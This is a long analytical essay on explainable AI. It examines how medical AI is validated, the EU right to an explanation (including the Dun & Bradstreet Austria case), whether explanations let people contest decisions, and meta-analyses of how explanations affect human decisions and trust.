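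The philosopher Alex John London argued more generally in 2019 that knowledge of causes in medicine is often incomplete, and that in such a field getting good results and verifying them can matter more than explaining how they come about.

Tests can also give practical information that an explanation of a single output would not. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* reports a multicentre trial of an AI that looks for bleeding on brain scans. The AI missed 45 bleeds, all of which the radiologists found, and it found all 12 that the radiologists missed. But it raised a false alarm on 12.65% of the scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. A hospital that knows this can use the AI as a second opinion and have a specialist check its alarms, without anyone there needing to know how the model works.

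*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool. They include whether the tests covered similar patients, what happens when the model is wrong, and who is accountable. None of the questions is about why the model gave a particular output.

### How models differ from medicines

A pill contains the same chemicals in every hospital, but a model's input depends on the local scanners, records and patients. Chanda's second melanoma model was 86.5% accurate on images set aside from its own data and 76.9% accurate on images from another clinic. Testing in several places helps only to the extent that they resemble the other places where the model will be used. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reports that all its centres were in Germany and that it had too few patients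 with the darkest skin types. Drug trials can also enrol unrepresentative patients, so the difference between drugs and models is one of degree.

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common the condition is among the patients tested. The brain-scan AI found 95.9% of bleeds. In an emergency department where 300 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, it would raise about 288 true alarms and 89 false ones, so 76% of its alarms would be right. In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 scans show one, the same error rates would produce about 96 true alarms and 114 false ones, so 46% would be right.

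Doctors also can't tell from an average success rate whether the next patient is an exception. Suppose a model is right for 90% of 1,000 patients. It could be right for 855 of the 900 who are under 80, but for only 45 of the 100 who are 80 or older. Testing by age would reveal this gap, and would have exposed the bias in Jabbour's model immediately. But the next patient may also be a smoker with diabetes and a pacemaker, and the testers may have seen only 20 such patients. If the model was right about 18 of them, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

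Drugs fail some patients too, but a doctor can often see that a patient isn't responding and change the prescription. If an AI wrongly calls a brain scan clear, the doctor may learn of the mistake only when the patient collapses. So the objection by Ghassemi and colleagues, that explanations can't justify a single decision, also partly applies to tests. Test results can make it reasonable to rely on the AI's answer for a patient like those in the tests, but they can't show that the answer is right for that patient.

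Drug trials usually measure what happens to patients, while many tests of AI measure only how often the model is right. An accurate model may not help patients, because doctors decide whether to follow its advice. In the brain-scan experiment, participants overruled correct advice, which a test of the AI alone would have missed. An average across doctors can also hide wide variation. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes research in which AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'.

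Outsiders can test a system only if they have access to it. Rozario and Čevora want transparency mainly because they regard independent validation as impossible without the training data. That may be too strong, because a hospital could run a closed model on its own past patients, whose diagnoses it already knows, and count the mistakes. The hospital would still need the supplier's permission and some assurance that those patients weren't in the training data, since a model usually does better on cases it was trained on. It would also need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

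### The defence of explanation

Cinà and colleagues answer seven criticisms of XAI in medicine. They agree that it can't replace rigorous testing and that doctors should use a readable model where possible. But they reject the choice between testing and explaining, because hospitals can do both.

They reply to Ghassemi and colleagues that the problem of single cases applies mainly to images. Unlike a pixel, a patient's glucose level or body mass index means something by itself, so if an explanation shows that a prediction depends on glucose, the doctor can consider whether that makes sense. Critics could reply that knowing what an input means doesn't reveal whether the model weighs it correctly, as with the patient whose age counted against the disease. But the doctor may have information that the model lacks, such as that the glucose reading is high only because a nurse took it just after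 a meal. An explanation that points to the reading then gives the doctor a specific reason to doubt the prediction, which no test on past patients could provide.

Some defend unreliable explanations on the grounds that every technology has failure modes and that people can work with one whose failures they understand. But a doctor who knows that an explanation method sometimes fails still can't tell whether it has failed on a particular patient. The method's reliability can also change between hospitals. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* found that an AI that assessed surgeons' skill gave more reliable explanations for one group of surgeons than another at one hospital. At a second hospital there was no difference, and at a third the difference was reversed. Explanations therefore need local testing too, which adds to the work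 of validation.

Cinà and colleagues accept that users can misread explanations or see only what confirms their beliefs, and that explanations don't suit everyone. They mainly propose training and better design. They point out that many researchers misuse p-values, a standard statistical measure, but that this is no reason to abandon significance tests. Training could well help, but they cite no experiment in which it enabled clinicians to catch a biased model. They also call for more research with users and concede that nobody has an objective measure of a good explanation, so a hospital choosing a product today has reason to be cautious.

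The weaknesses of trials are a more persuasive argument for explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients, and most new drugs fail in them. An explanation can expose a bad model before anyone pays for a trial. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. The model might do well in tests at the hospital that supplied its data but fail at hospitals where priests visit at different times. Someone who saw from an explanation that the model used priest visits would know to test for this.

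Critics already accept that use of XAI. But rejecting models because their reasons look implausible is risky. Rozario and Čevora mention research in which explanations helped identify previously unknown features of knee X-rays that predict pain. A reviewer who insisted on familiar reasons might have rejected that model.

Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. They say that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to understand how the equipment can go wrong, and that AI is more like an X-ray machine than a drug. They add that ignorance of how a drug works is a problem to solve, not an example to follow. But a radiographer needs to know how the machine works and when it fails, and doesn't ask for a justification of each image. That knowledge comes from transparency, training and test results, not from a heatmap.

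Letham and colleagues developed a readable model that predicted strokes as accurately as the best machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as the scoring charts doctors already use. This suggests that using a readable model does not always mean sacrificing accuracy, though the sacrifice is harder to avoid with images because fewer readable models exist for them.

Their last argument concerns the doctor's role. AI can be biased against groups of patients, become unreliable when its data changes, and spread very quickly, so they want it to receive more oversight than other medical products. They also fear that care would become less humane if doctors merely followed a proven system's recommendations. Better test results wouldn't remove that worry. But oversight requires doctors to notice faults, and Jabbour's participants mostly didn't, even when shown the evidence.

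Hospitals can test explanations the same way they test models, as the brain-scan trial did. The difference between Chanda's two melanoma systems suggests that the result applies only to the version tested.

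## Explanations owed to people affected by a decision

A hospital can use test results to decide whether to adopt an AI, but a refused loan applicant can't use the lender's test results to find out whether the model was wrong about them. The applicant also has little interest in trusting the model. They want the loan, and they can get it either through recourse, which means changing something, such as paying down debt, and applying again, or by contesting the refusal and persuading the lender to reverse it.

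*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse from contestation. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the decision and looks to the lender for advice, while one who contests the decision believes it was a mistake. The lender may lose money or reputation by admitting a mistake. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if the person gets information they can use to demand its reversal. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

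### CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading European case began when a mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the assessment, it replied that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. This information suggested, contrary to the assessment, that her credit standing was very good.

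An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Vienna city authorities declined to enforce the ruling because, in their view, the firm had done enough. CK went to a second court, which had to decide exactly what explanation the firm owed her. The court's expert proposed a long list of disclosures, including the mathematical formula and the value CK had received for each factor. The expert also wanted the firm to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

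The second court referred the question to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right. The judges reasoned that the GDPR lets people state their view of a fully automated decision and contest it, and that they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it.

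An explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula doesn't satisfy this requirement, and neither does describing every step of the computation. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for failing to give such an explanation.

The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out plausible explanations that don't reflect how the decision was made. If Dun & Bradstreet had one profile that made CK look creditworthy and another that led to the refusal, it had to explain how it arrived at the second. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

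### Three rights in EU law

EU law now provides a right to an explanation in three places:

| Provision | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and expected consequences for the person | 25 May 2018 |
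| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems, with similar effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, in the Act as adopted |
| Consumer Credit Directive (2023), Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance to state one's view, and a review | 20 November 2026 |

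The GDPR's condition that a decision be solely automated could exclude the applicant if a loan officer makes the final decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender whose officers nearly always follow the model's score would probably meet that test, while one whose officers often override it might not. The Consumer Credit Directive avoids this problem because it requires only that automated processing be involved. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes that member states had until November 2025 to write the directive's rules into national law. Those rules have applied for only about two weeks.

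Article 86 may not help the applicant. It applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) concludes that it leaves credit scoring to the directive. It may do more for people rejected by a hiring system. Its starting date is less certain than the other two, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

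The United States has no general right to an explanation, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but lenders there must give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex model did not excuse a lender from this duty. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains. From January 2027, a Colorado law will require explanations for a broader range of consequential decisions.

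### What an applicant can do with an explanation

The refused applicant's list of SHAP attributions meets part of the EU standard, since it is short and shows which data counted. But it doesn't tell the applicant whether different data would have changed the decision. The Court of Justice suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed partly to help people contest decisions.

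The counterfactual in the loan example works fairly well for recourse because it gives the applicant a level of debt to aim for. Huang and Grote use three kinds of case to examine whether counterfactuals are as useful for contesting a decision.

- **A mistake in the data.** A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual would expose the mistake if it named a ratio that she already meets, but the bank may send her one about something else. It would be simpler to show her the record.
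- **Discrimination.** Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, lost out on low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. To build a case, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also needed to show that his illness had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work.
- **An unusual person.** A model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the usual pattern doesn't apply.

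The first case doesn't really need an explanation, because the GDPR separately entitles people to see their data and check that it is correct. The second shows why one counterfactual can rarely provide both useful advice and evidence of discrimination, because useful advice concerns things people can change, while discrimination often concerns things they can't, such as race or age.

Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but select her for an interview if she were a white man. Ruling this out requires testing every combination of changes. If each characteristic has one alternative value, there are seven combinations for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

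Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. Behm could then have asked about the personality test directly. They would limit the number because repeated queries can reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model. Case workers would also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is reasonable.

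### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Some explanations look absurd, which seems like a good reason to overturn a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that it is a weaker reason than it seems. They describe a lender that approves a loan when

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the data on file, p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and τ is the lender's threshold. By the lender's own policy, the right decision depends on whether p(x) > τ, where x is the correct data and p is the true chance of repayment for people with that data.

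Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's score. That makes little sense, so the model has probably made a mistake, but the mistake may be in somebody else's score. This applicant's 0.42 could be exactly right, while a similar person who asks for slightly more gets 0.44 when the correct score is 0.40. The explanation would then have exposed a real error, even though the refusal was correct.

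Counterfactuals have the same weakness. If owing £50 less would have led to approval, a rejected applicant can object that two nearly identical people should get the same decision. Even if that's right, the mistake could be the approval. Small differences also sometimes justify different decisions. For example, a lender can refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

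Freiesleben and colleagues prove that LIME, counterfactuals and a third method called Anchors, which looks for simple rules behind a prediction, can at most reveal an error somewhere near the applicant. Most models make such errors, so finding one says little about a particular refusal. They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal:

1. **Equally good models disagree.** Suppose the lender trains 100 models that are equally well supported by the data, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong. A lender that picked one at random therefore had at least a 40% chance of getting this applicant wrong.
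2. **The data is wrong.** The applicant shows that correcting the record would change the model's decision.
3. **The model lacked an important fact.** A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay. A loan applicant might show that they missed payments only while they were in hospital.

None of these requires an account of how the model weighed its inputs. The first does require the lender to train and check many models, and agreement among them wouldn't prove much if they had all learned the same mistake. The third leaves the applicant to persuade the lender that the new fact matters enough to change the decision.

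Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that XAI explanations alone don't satisfy the GDPR. The Court of Justice didn't go that far, and was willing to let a national court accept something very like a counterfactual. The two positions are closer than they look, because a counterfactual can be enough to start a review but not enough to win it. The proof also covers only mistakes in prediction, whereas an applicant whose race changed the decision has grounds for complaint even if the model's estimate was accurate.

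Explanations can be a poor guide to recourse as well. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show that if a model can be arbitrarily complex, a counterfactual explanation of one case reveals essentially nothing about the model's other predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a similar limit for SHAP. The applicant knows that £9,000 of debt would have led to approval, with a score of 0.51, but the model might still refuse someone who owes £8,900.

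The same explanations become informative if the model is simple or its output changes smoothly. If the lender also guaranteed that the score never changes by more than 0.02 per £1,000 of debt, any debt between £8,500 and £9,500 would give a score of at least 0.50, with everything else the same. The applicant could then plan around that range.

### When the company chooses the explanation

A company that has several accurate explanations for a decision can give the one that suits it best. Huang and Grote imagine that an employer's model rejects a job applicant named Kenji. The model would have accepted him if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. If the employer mentions only his experience, it gives him an accurate explanation but hides his best ground for complaint. The philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking".

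A company has similar freedom with attributions, because different methods and settings often give different results. Günther and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Bordt and colleagues, *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts*, which found that such explanations don't serve their purpose in many legal settings. A lender could run several methods on the same refusal and send the applicant the least embarrassing result. This requires no tampering, unlike the rigged models that Slack and colleagues built, and an inspector who repeated the chosen calculation would find nothing wrong with it.

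Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require companies to give the explanation that best helps the person understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this wouldn't be enough for Kenji, who should be able to contest a rejection that wouldn't have happened if he had been white, even if his race wasn't the main reason for it. Their proposal to let people ask their own questions would at least stop the employer from choosing the explanation.

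### Giving reasons instead

Górski argues that technical explanations create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies comply with the law on paper but consumers learn nothing they can use. Górski thinks lenders should instead justify their decisions by setting out the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them. We don't ask judges to explain their rulings by describing their brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert also has to do more than report that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should do the same.

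A justification would give the applicant something to dispute. If the lender says it refuses anyone with three missed payments in a year, the applicant can show that there were only two, or argue that the rule is unfair. But a lender could also offer respectable reasons that had nothing to do with the model's score and so did not describe the procedure "actually applied". Górski suggests that language models, supported by a layer of logical rules, might eventually write the justifications, but such models are good at producing reasons that sound right whether or not they are the real ones.

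A lender using a readable model, such as a points table, wouldn't have to choose between justifying a decision and explaining it accurately, because the same rule would do both. Górski reports that banks already tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, although they use the readability mainly for their own development work.

Researchers disagree about how well existing methods could meet legal requirements. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) treats compliance as a matter of degree and ranks methods by their potential to comply. *An Uninterpretable Right* calls the legal rights reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning don't match. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect law and XAI fails to do so.

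### Explanations that discourage appeals

A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found that explanations led to fewer challenges to decisions, rather than the increase that might be expected if explanations help people contest them. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, reports that 859 UK adults imagined losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. One group learned how the AI worked in general, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

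On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 if they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 if they learned how it reached its recommendation.

The researchers view this result favorably. They found that explanations made the process seem fairer, mainly by making people feel respected, and suggest that explanations could strengthen the legitimacy of AI-assisted rulings. Some people may have planned to appeal only because they wrongly believed the AI was arbitrary, and an explanation that corrected this belief would have spared them a pointless appeal.

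The less comfortable reading is that the explanations pacified people. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn that explanations can create an illusion of accountability while the real reasons for a decision escape scrutiny. In the Dublin study, a general account of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93 for an account of the recommendation itself. This supports the less comfortable reading, because people can't learn from a general account whether the AI got their own case right.

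The fall in appeals could mean that explanations inform people or that they merely soothe them. Suppose that 10 of 100 unfavourable rulings are wrong and that, without explanations, people appeal 50 of the 100, including 5 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they appeal only 38. Those 38 might include 8 of the wrong rulings if the explanations inform people, but only 4 if they merely soothe them. To tell the difference, researchers would have to give people both sound and faulty rulings and see which ones they challenge.

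The participants also had nothing at stake. Someone who had really lost a case might read the explanation more critically, or might be more relieved to have an excuse to give up. Even with an explanation, the participants' average intention to appeal stayed slightly above the middle of the scale.

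## What surveys and meta-analyses of the research show

The Dublin study covered only one kind of decision. The fourth premise of the case against XAI is that researchers across the field seldom test explanations on people, and find small effects when they do. Several groups have counted how many papers include a human test, and their estimates range from under 1% to about a third. Others have pooled the results of many experiments to check the size of the effects.

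### Counting the tests

*Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) reports an early count of XAI papers that tested their work on people. Its title adapts that of a book about programmers who design software for themselves instead of for its users. The count drew on the reading list for a 2017 workshop on XAI, compiled by researchers in the field. Fourteen of the listed papers were about XAI and presented something testable on people. Four of the 14 (29%) reported such a test, including the paper that introduced LIME. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg called this a "light scan". They didn't ask for a human experiment in every paper, and they thought cheaper substitutes were reasonable while a method was still in development.

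For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method. Only 22% included a user study, and only 23% of those studies used experts in the relevant field. So only 16 of the 312 papers, about 5%, tested their method on the kind of professional who might use it. A third of the papers offered only a few convincing-looking examples as evidence. That share fell over the period as more researchers measured their explanations by computer, but the share with a user study stayed at around 20%.

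A weakness of the computer measurements is that they test faithfulness to the model less often than plausibility, meaning agreement with what people already know or believe. Plausibility was one of the two properties tested most often in the research that Nauta and colleagues reviewed. Most papers that measured anything covered only one or two of the twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues consider important.

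Some researchers have a principled reason to leave users out of their evaluations. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over those that better reflect what the model did. This is a fair reason not to test a method on users if it is meant only to describe a model correctly. But if a researcher claims that the method will help doctors or loan officers make better decisions, only a test on people can show that.

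The 22% also counts only user studies reported in the paper that introduced a method, so it leaves out any that other researchers ran later. The twelve conferences are mostly about AI and machine learning, and none specialises in human–computer interaction, where many such studies appear. Nauta and colleagues read only the main text, so they would have missed a user study in an appendix.

### "Fewer than 1%"

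Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they searched Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers that mentioned explainable, interpretable or transparent AI in the title or abstract. A narrower search for words about human testing left 253. Three people scored each of these papers and judged that 16 were off topic, 109 had no human test and 128 had one. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

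The 0.7% figure is based on the assumption that none of the other 18,001 papers, which nobody scored, contains a test on people. Its accuracy therefore depends on how good the narrower search was. Suh and colleagues list the search terms, which were "human" or "user", or a close variant, just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study". The search would have missed an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 200 participants" or an experiment with 50 radiologists, unless the abstract also used one of the listed phrases.

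Other searches suggest that Suh and colleagues' search missed many studies. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* covers 68 user studies of a single method, saliency maps. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found 235 articles, 67 from databases and 168 by following citations. Each included a behavioural experiment on one of three common types of explanation and measured how well people did a task. That is nearly twice the 128 articles that Suh and colleagues found for XAI as a whole. The comparison is rough because the searches used different databases and probably covered different dates.

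Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise their figure to only 7%. The arithmetic is right, so it is hard to believe that most XAI papers include a human test. But they chose the factor of ten for the sake of argument. They could have estimated the error by reading a random sample of the 18,001 papers. If they had read 200 and found ten with a human test, for example, the estimate would have been that the search missed about 900.

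The 18,254 papers are also a problem, because many of them may have had nothing to test on users. The search caught any paper whose abstract had a word like "transparent" next to "AI". An essay on transparency in AI law, or a study that used SHAP to find out which soil measurements predict crop yields, would count as a paper whose explanations weren't tested. Suh and colleagues accept that researchers who use explanations to make scientific discoveries needn't test them on people. They think such papers are a small minority, but they didn't count them.

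The mix of papers probably explains much of the gap between 0.7% and the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found. If 4,000 of the 18,254 papers introduced a new explanation method and 22% of those included a user study, that would be 880 papers, or 4.8% of the total. The search found only 128, so it would have missed about 750, which is possible for a search that doesn't look for the phrase "user study".

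| Papers counted | Number | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|
| A workshop reading list, 2017 | 14 | 29% |
| Explainable reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error) | 25 | 32% |
| New explanation methods at twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | 312 | 22% |
| Any mention of explainable, interpretable or transparent AI | 18,254 | 0.7% |

The figure for reinforcement learning comes from a 2021 survey by Wells and Bednarz, which Suh and colleagues cite. The three counts based on reading every paper fall between 22% and 32%. The first half of the premise, that researchers usually don't test new methods on people, is therefore right, but one in five is a much better estimate of how often they do than one in 140.

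Suh and colleagues' stronger criticism is of the quality of the tests they did find. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Some used only two or three experts, and many used students in place of the pilots or doctors who were supposed to benefit. In some, the researchers just asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. All 235 articles in Haag's search measured performance, but 82 of them couldn't show whether explanations helped. Haag had to drop these because they had no control group that worked with the AI's advice alone or with no help.

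Suh and colleagues also misdescribe the 2017 count. They write that none of the 23 papers on the list included empirical testing, but the 2017 paper's table shows four that did, along with a fifth that was off topic. Of the 253 papers in their own review, 11 cited the 2017 paper and its call for human testing. Six of those 11 included a human test, about the same rate as among the rest.

These counts also help reconcile the last two premises of the case against XAI, because a small share of a large literature can still be hundreds of experiments, enough to estimate an average effect.

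### How much explanations improve decisions

Experiments on explanations use different tasks and scoring, so a meta-analysis first has to put their results on a common scale. The usual choice is the standardised mean difference:

d = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary within a group. Suppose loan officers who see only the model's recommendation judge 70% of applications correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If explanations raised the average to 75%, the effect would be 0.5 standard deviations.

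Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles, giving more weight to the more precise results. All the studies used tasks with right and wrong answers and compared separate groups of people.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation, against the AI's advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice with an explanation, against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |

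An effect of 0.09 is very small. It would raise the loan officers' accuracy from 70% to 70.9%, or nine more correct decisions in every thousand. If scores follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the group with explanations would outscore a person picked at random from the other group about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. For the effect of 0.52, the figure is 64%.

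Most of the benefit of explainable AI therefore seems to come from its advice. The effect of the advice alone can't be calculated by subtracting one effect from the other, which would give 0.43, because the two comparisons draw on different sets of experiments. But a company that tested its explainable system only against unaided staff could report a respectable improvement even if the explanations did nothing.

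The unit also makes some effects look smaller than they are. If everyone has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 14.5 percentage points on a ten-question test and 4.6 on a hundred-question test. A gain of two percentage points would then be an effect of 0.14 on the short test and 0.44 on the long one. So 0.09 doesn't correspond to any fixed number of percentage points, and experiments with few questions lower it.

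Earlier meta-analyses reached much the same result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles. According to Haag, it reported a positive effect overall. But it found no effect when it compared explanations with the AI's predictions alone. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) pooled 16 studies and also found an effect of 0.09, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18.

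The 2026 result was statistically significant, unlike the 2024 result, because twice as many studies had narrowed the interval around the estimate. The estimate itself hadn't grown. The three analyses overlap, and Haag took some of the figures for individual experiments from Schemmer and colleagues, so the agreement between the three is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Weaker studies, larger effects

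Haag also rated each study for risk of bias, using a standard checklist from medical research. The checklist covers, for instance, whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random, removed participants afterwards or reported only some of their results. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk.

Explanations had the largest effect, 0.28, in the four studies with a high risk of bias. In the low-risk studies the effect was 0.05, which was not significantly different from zero. Excluding only the high-risk studies lowers the overall effect from 0.09 to 0.07, which is no longer significant. Poor research may therefore account for some of the small overall benefit.

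Comparing Haag's two analyses shows how far to trust this pattern:

| Effect of explanations over AI advice alone | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| High risk of bias | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Feature attributions | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Similar examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Counterfactuals | 0.17 | −0.02 |

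Studies at high risk of bias reported the largest effects both times, and low-risk studies reported small ones. The effect in studies that raised some concerns went from slightly negative to slightly positive, but the 2026 result is unclear because Haag reports it as significant and gives an interval that includes zero. Bias doesn't seem to inflate every result. When Haag compared explained advice with no advice, low-risk studies showed a larger effect than those that raised some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), though the difference could be due to chance.

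The figures for types of explanation are even less stable. Attributions had the smallest effect in the 2024 analysis and the largest in the 2026 one, while the effect of counterfactuals fell from 0.17 to just below zero. The differences between types were not significant in either analysis, so the 2026 ranking is not a good reason for a designer to choose attributions.

The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, which is consistent with anything from a slight harm to a modest benefit, so the nonsignificant result doesn't prove that explanations are useless. The interval does make a large average benefit unlikely, at least for the explanations and tasks that researchers have tested so far.

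Even a modest benefit could be worth having. Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year and explanations raise its officers' accuracy by 0.9 points, as in the example above. The officers would make 900 more correct decisions a year. If each explanation takes a minute to read, they would spend about 1,700 hours reading them, roughly one full-time job. Many lenders would accept that trade. But if the true effect is zero, the lender would pay for those hours without any improvement in accuracy.

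### What the average leaves out

An average effect near zero can result from large effects that cancel out. As in the invented example earlier, explanations can lead people to accept more of an AI's right answers but correct fewer of its wrong ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Haag pooled only overall accuracy, so we can't tell from the effect of 0.09 whether explanations help people catch errors, which is what critics and defenders most want to know. Haag also wanted to test whether the AI's accuracy changed the effect, but too many studies didn't report the necessary information or were too similar to each other.

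Effects also varied between experiments. In the comparison with AI advice alone, chance could explain about half of the variation, and most of the rest came from five unusual results. When Haag removed them, the variation fell sharply and the average effect barely changed, at 0.10. The average is therefore robust to these outliers, but it doesn't predict how a particular explanation will affect a particular task.

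Haag suggests that the results vary because an explanation helps when its form suits the task. The argument resembles Fok and Weld's rule about verification, but Haag didn't test either idea. Haag sorted explanations into attributions, examples and counterfactuals, and each category can include explanations that people can check and others that they can't. Sorting the same experiments by how easily people could verify the answer would be a better test of the defenders' claim that good explanations work.

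The criteria for including studies further limit what the result covers. Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice might have improved their later answers. That reason is sound, but the rule excludes designs like the melanoma experiments by Chanda and colleagues, the second of which found a clear benefit. Haag also excluded tasks with a sliding scale, such as estimating the price of an apartment, and explanations that people saw only after answering, which might help them learn for next time. In some studies, the comparison group saw how confident the AI was, which is useful in itself and leaves less for an explanation to add.

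The review of saliency maps also found mixed results. Heatmaps can improve people's performance, but null effects and even worse performance are "quite common". Benefits were less common in tasks that focused on the image than in tasks that focused on the AI. This is roughly what critics would expect if heatmaps suit developers studying a model better than doctors reading a scan.

### The link between explainability and trust

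DARPA wanted explanations to produce appropriate trust as well as better decisions. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies of explainability and trust and found a correlation of about 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in trust that explainability accounts for, which here is about 4%.

Atf and Lewis call this correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results. It is weak by the scale they use, in which correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 are weak, so the abstract overstates it.

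On the other hand, "4% of the variation" makes the link sound weaker than it would be in an experiment. If half of the participants received explanations and the rest didn't, a correlation of 0.194 would mean a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations:

d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) = 0.388 ÷ 0.981 ≈ 0.40

That is more than four times the effect of 0.09 that Haag found for performance. Taken at face value, the two results suggest that explanations increase people's trust much more than they improve their decisions. Several experiments described earlier, including the first melanoma study, showed the same pattern.

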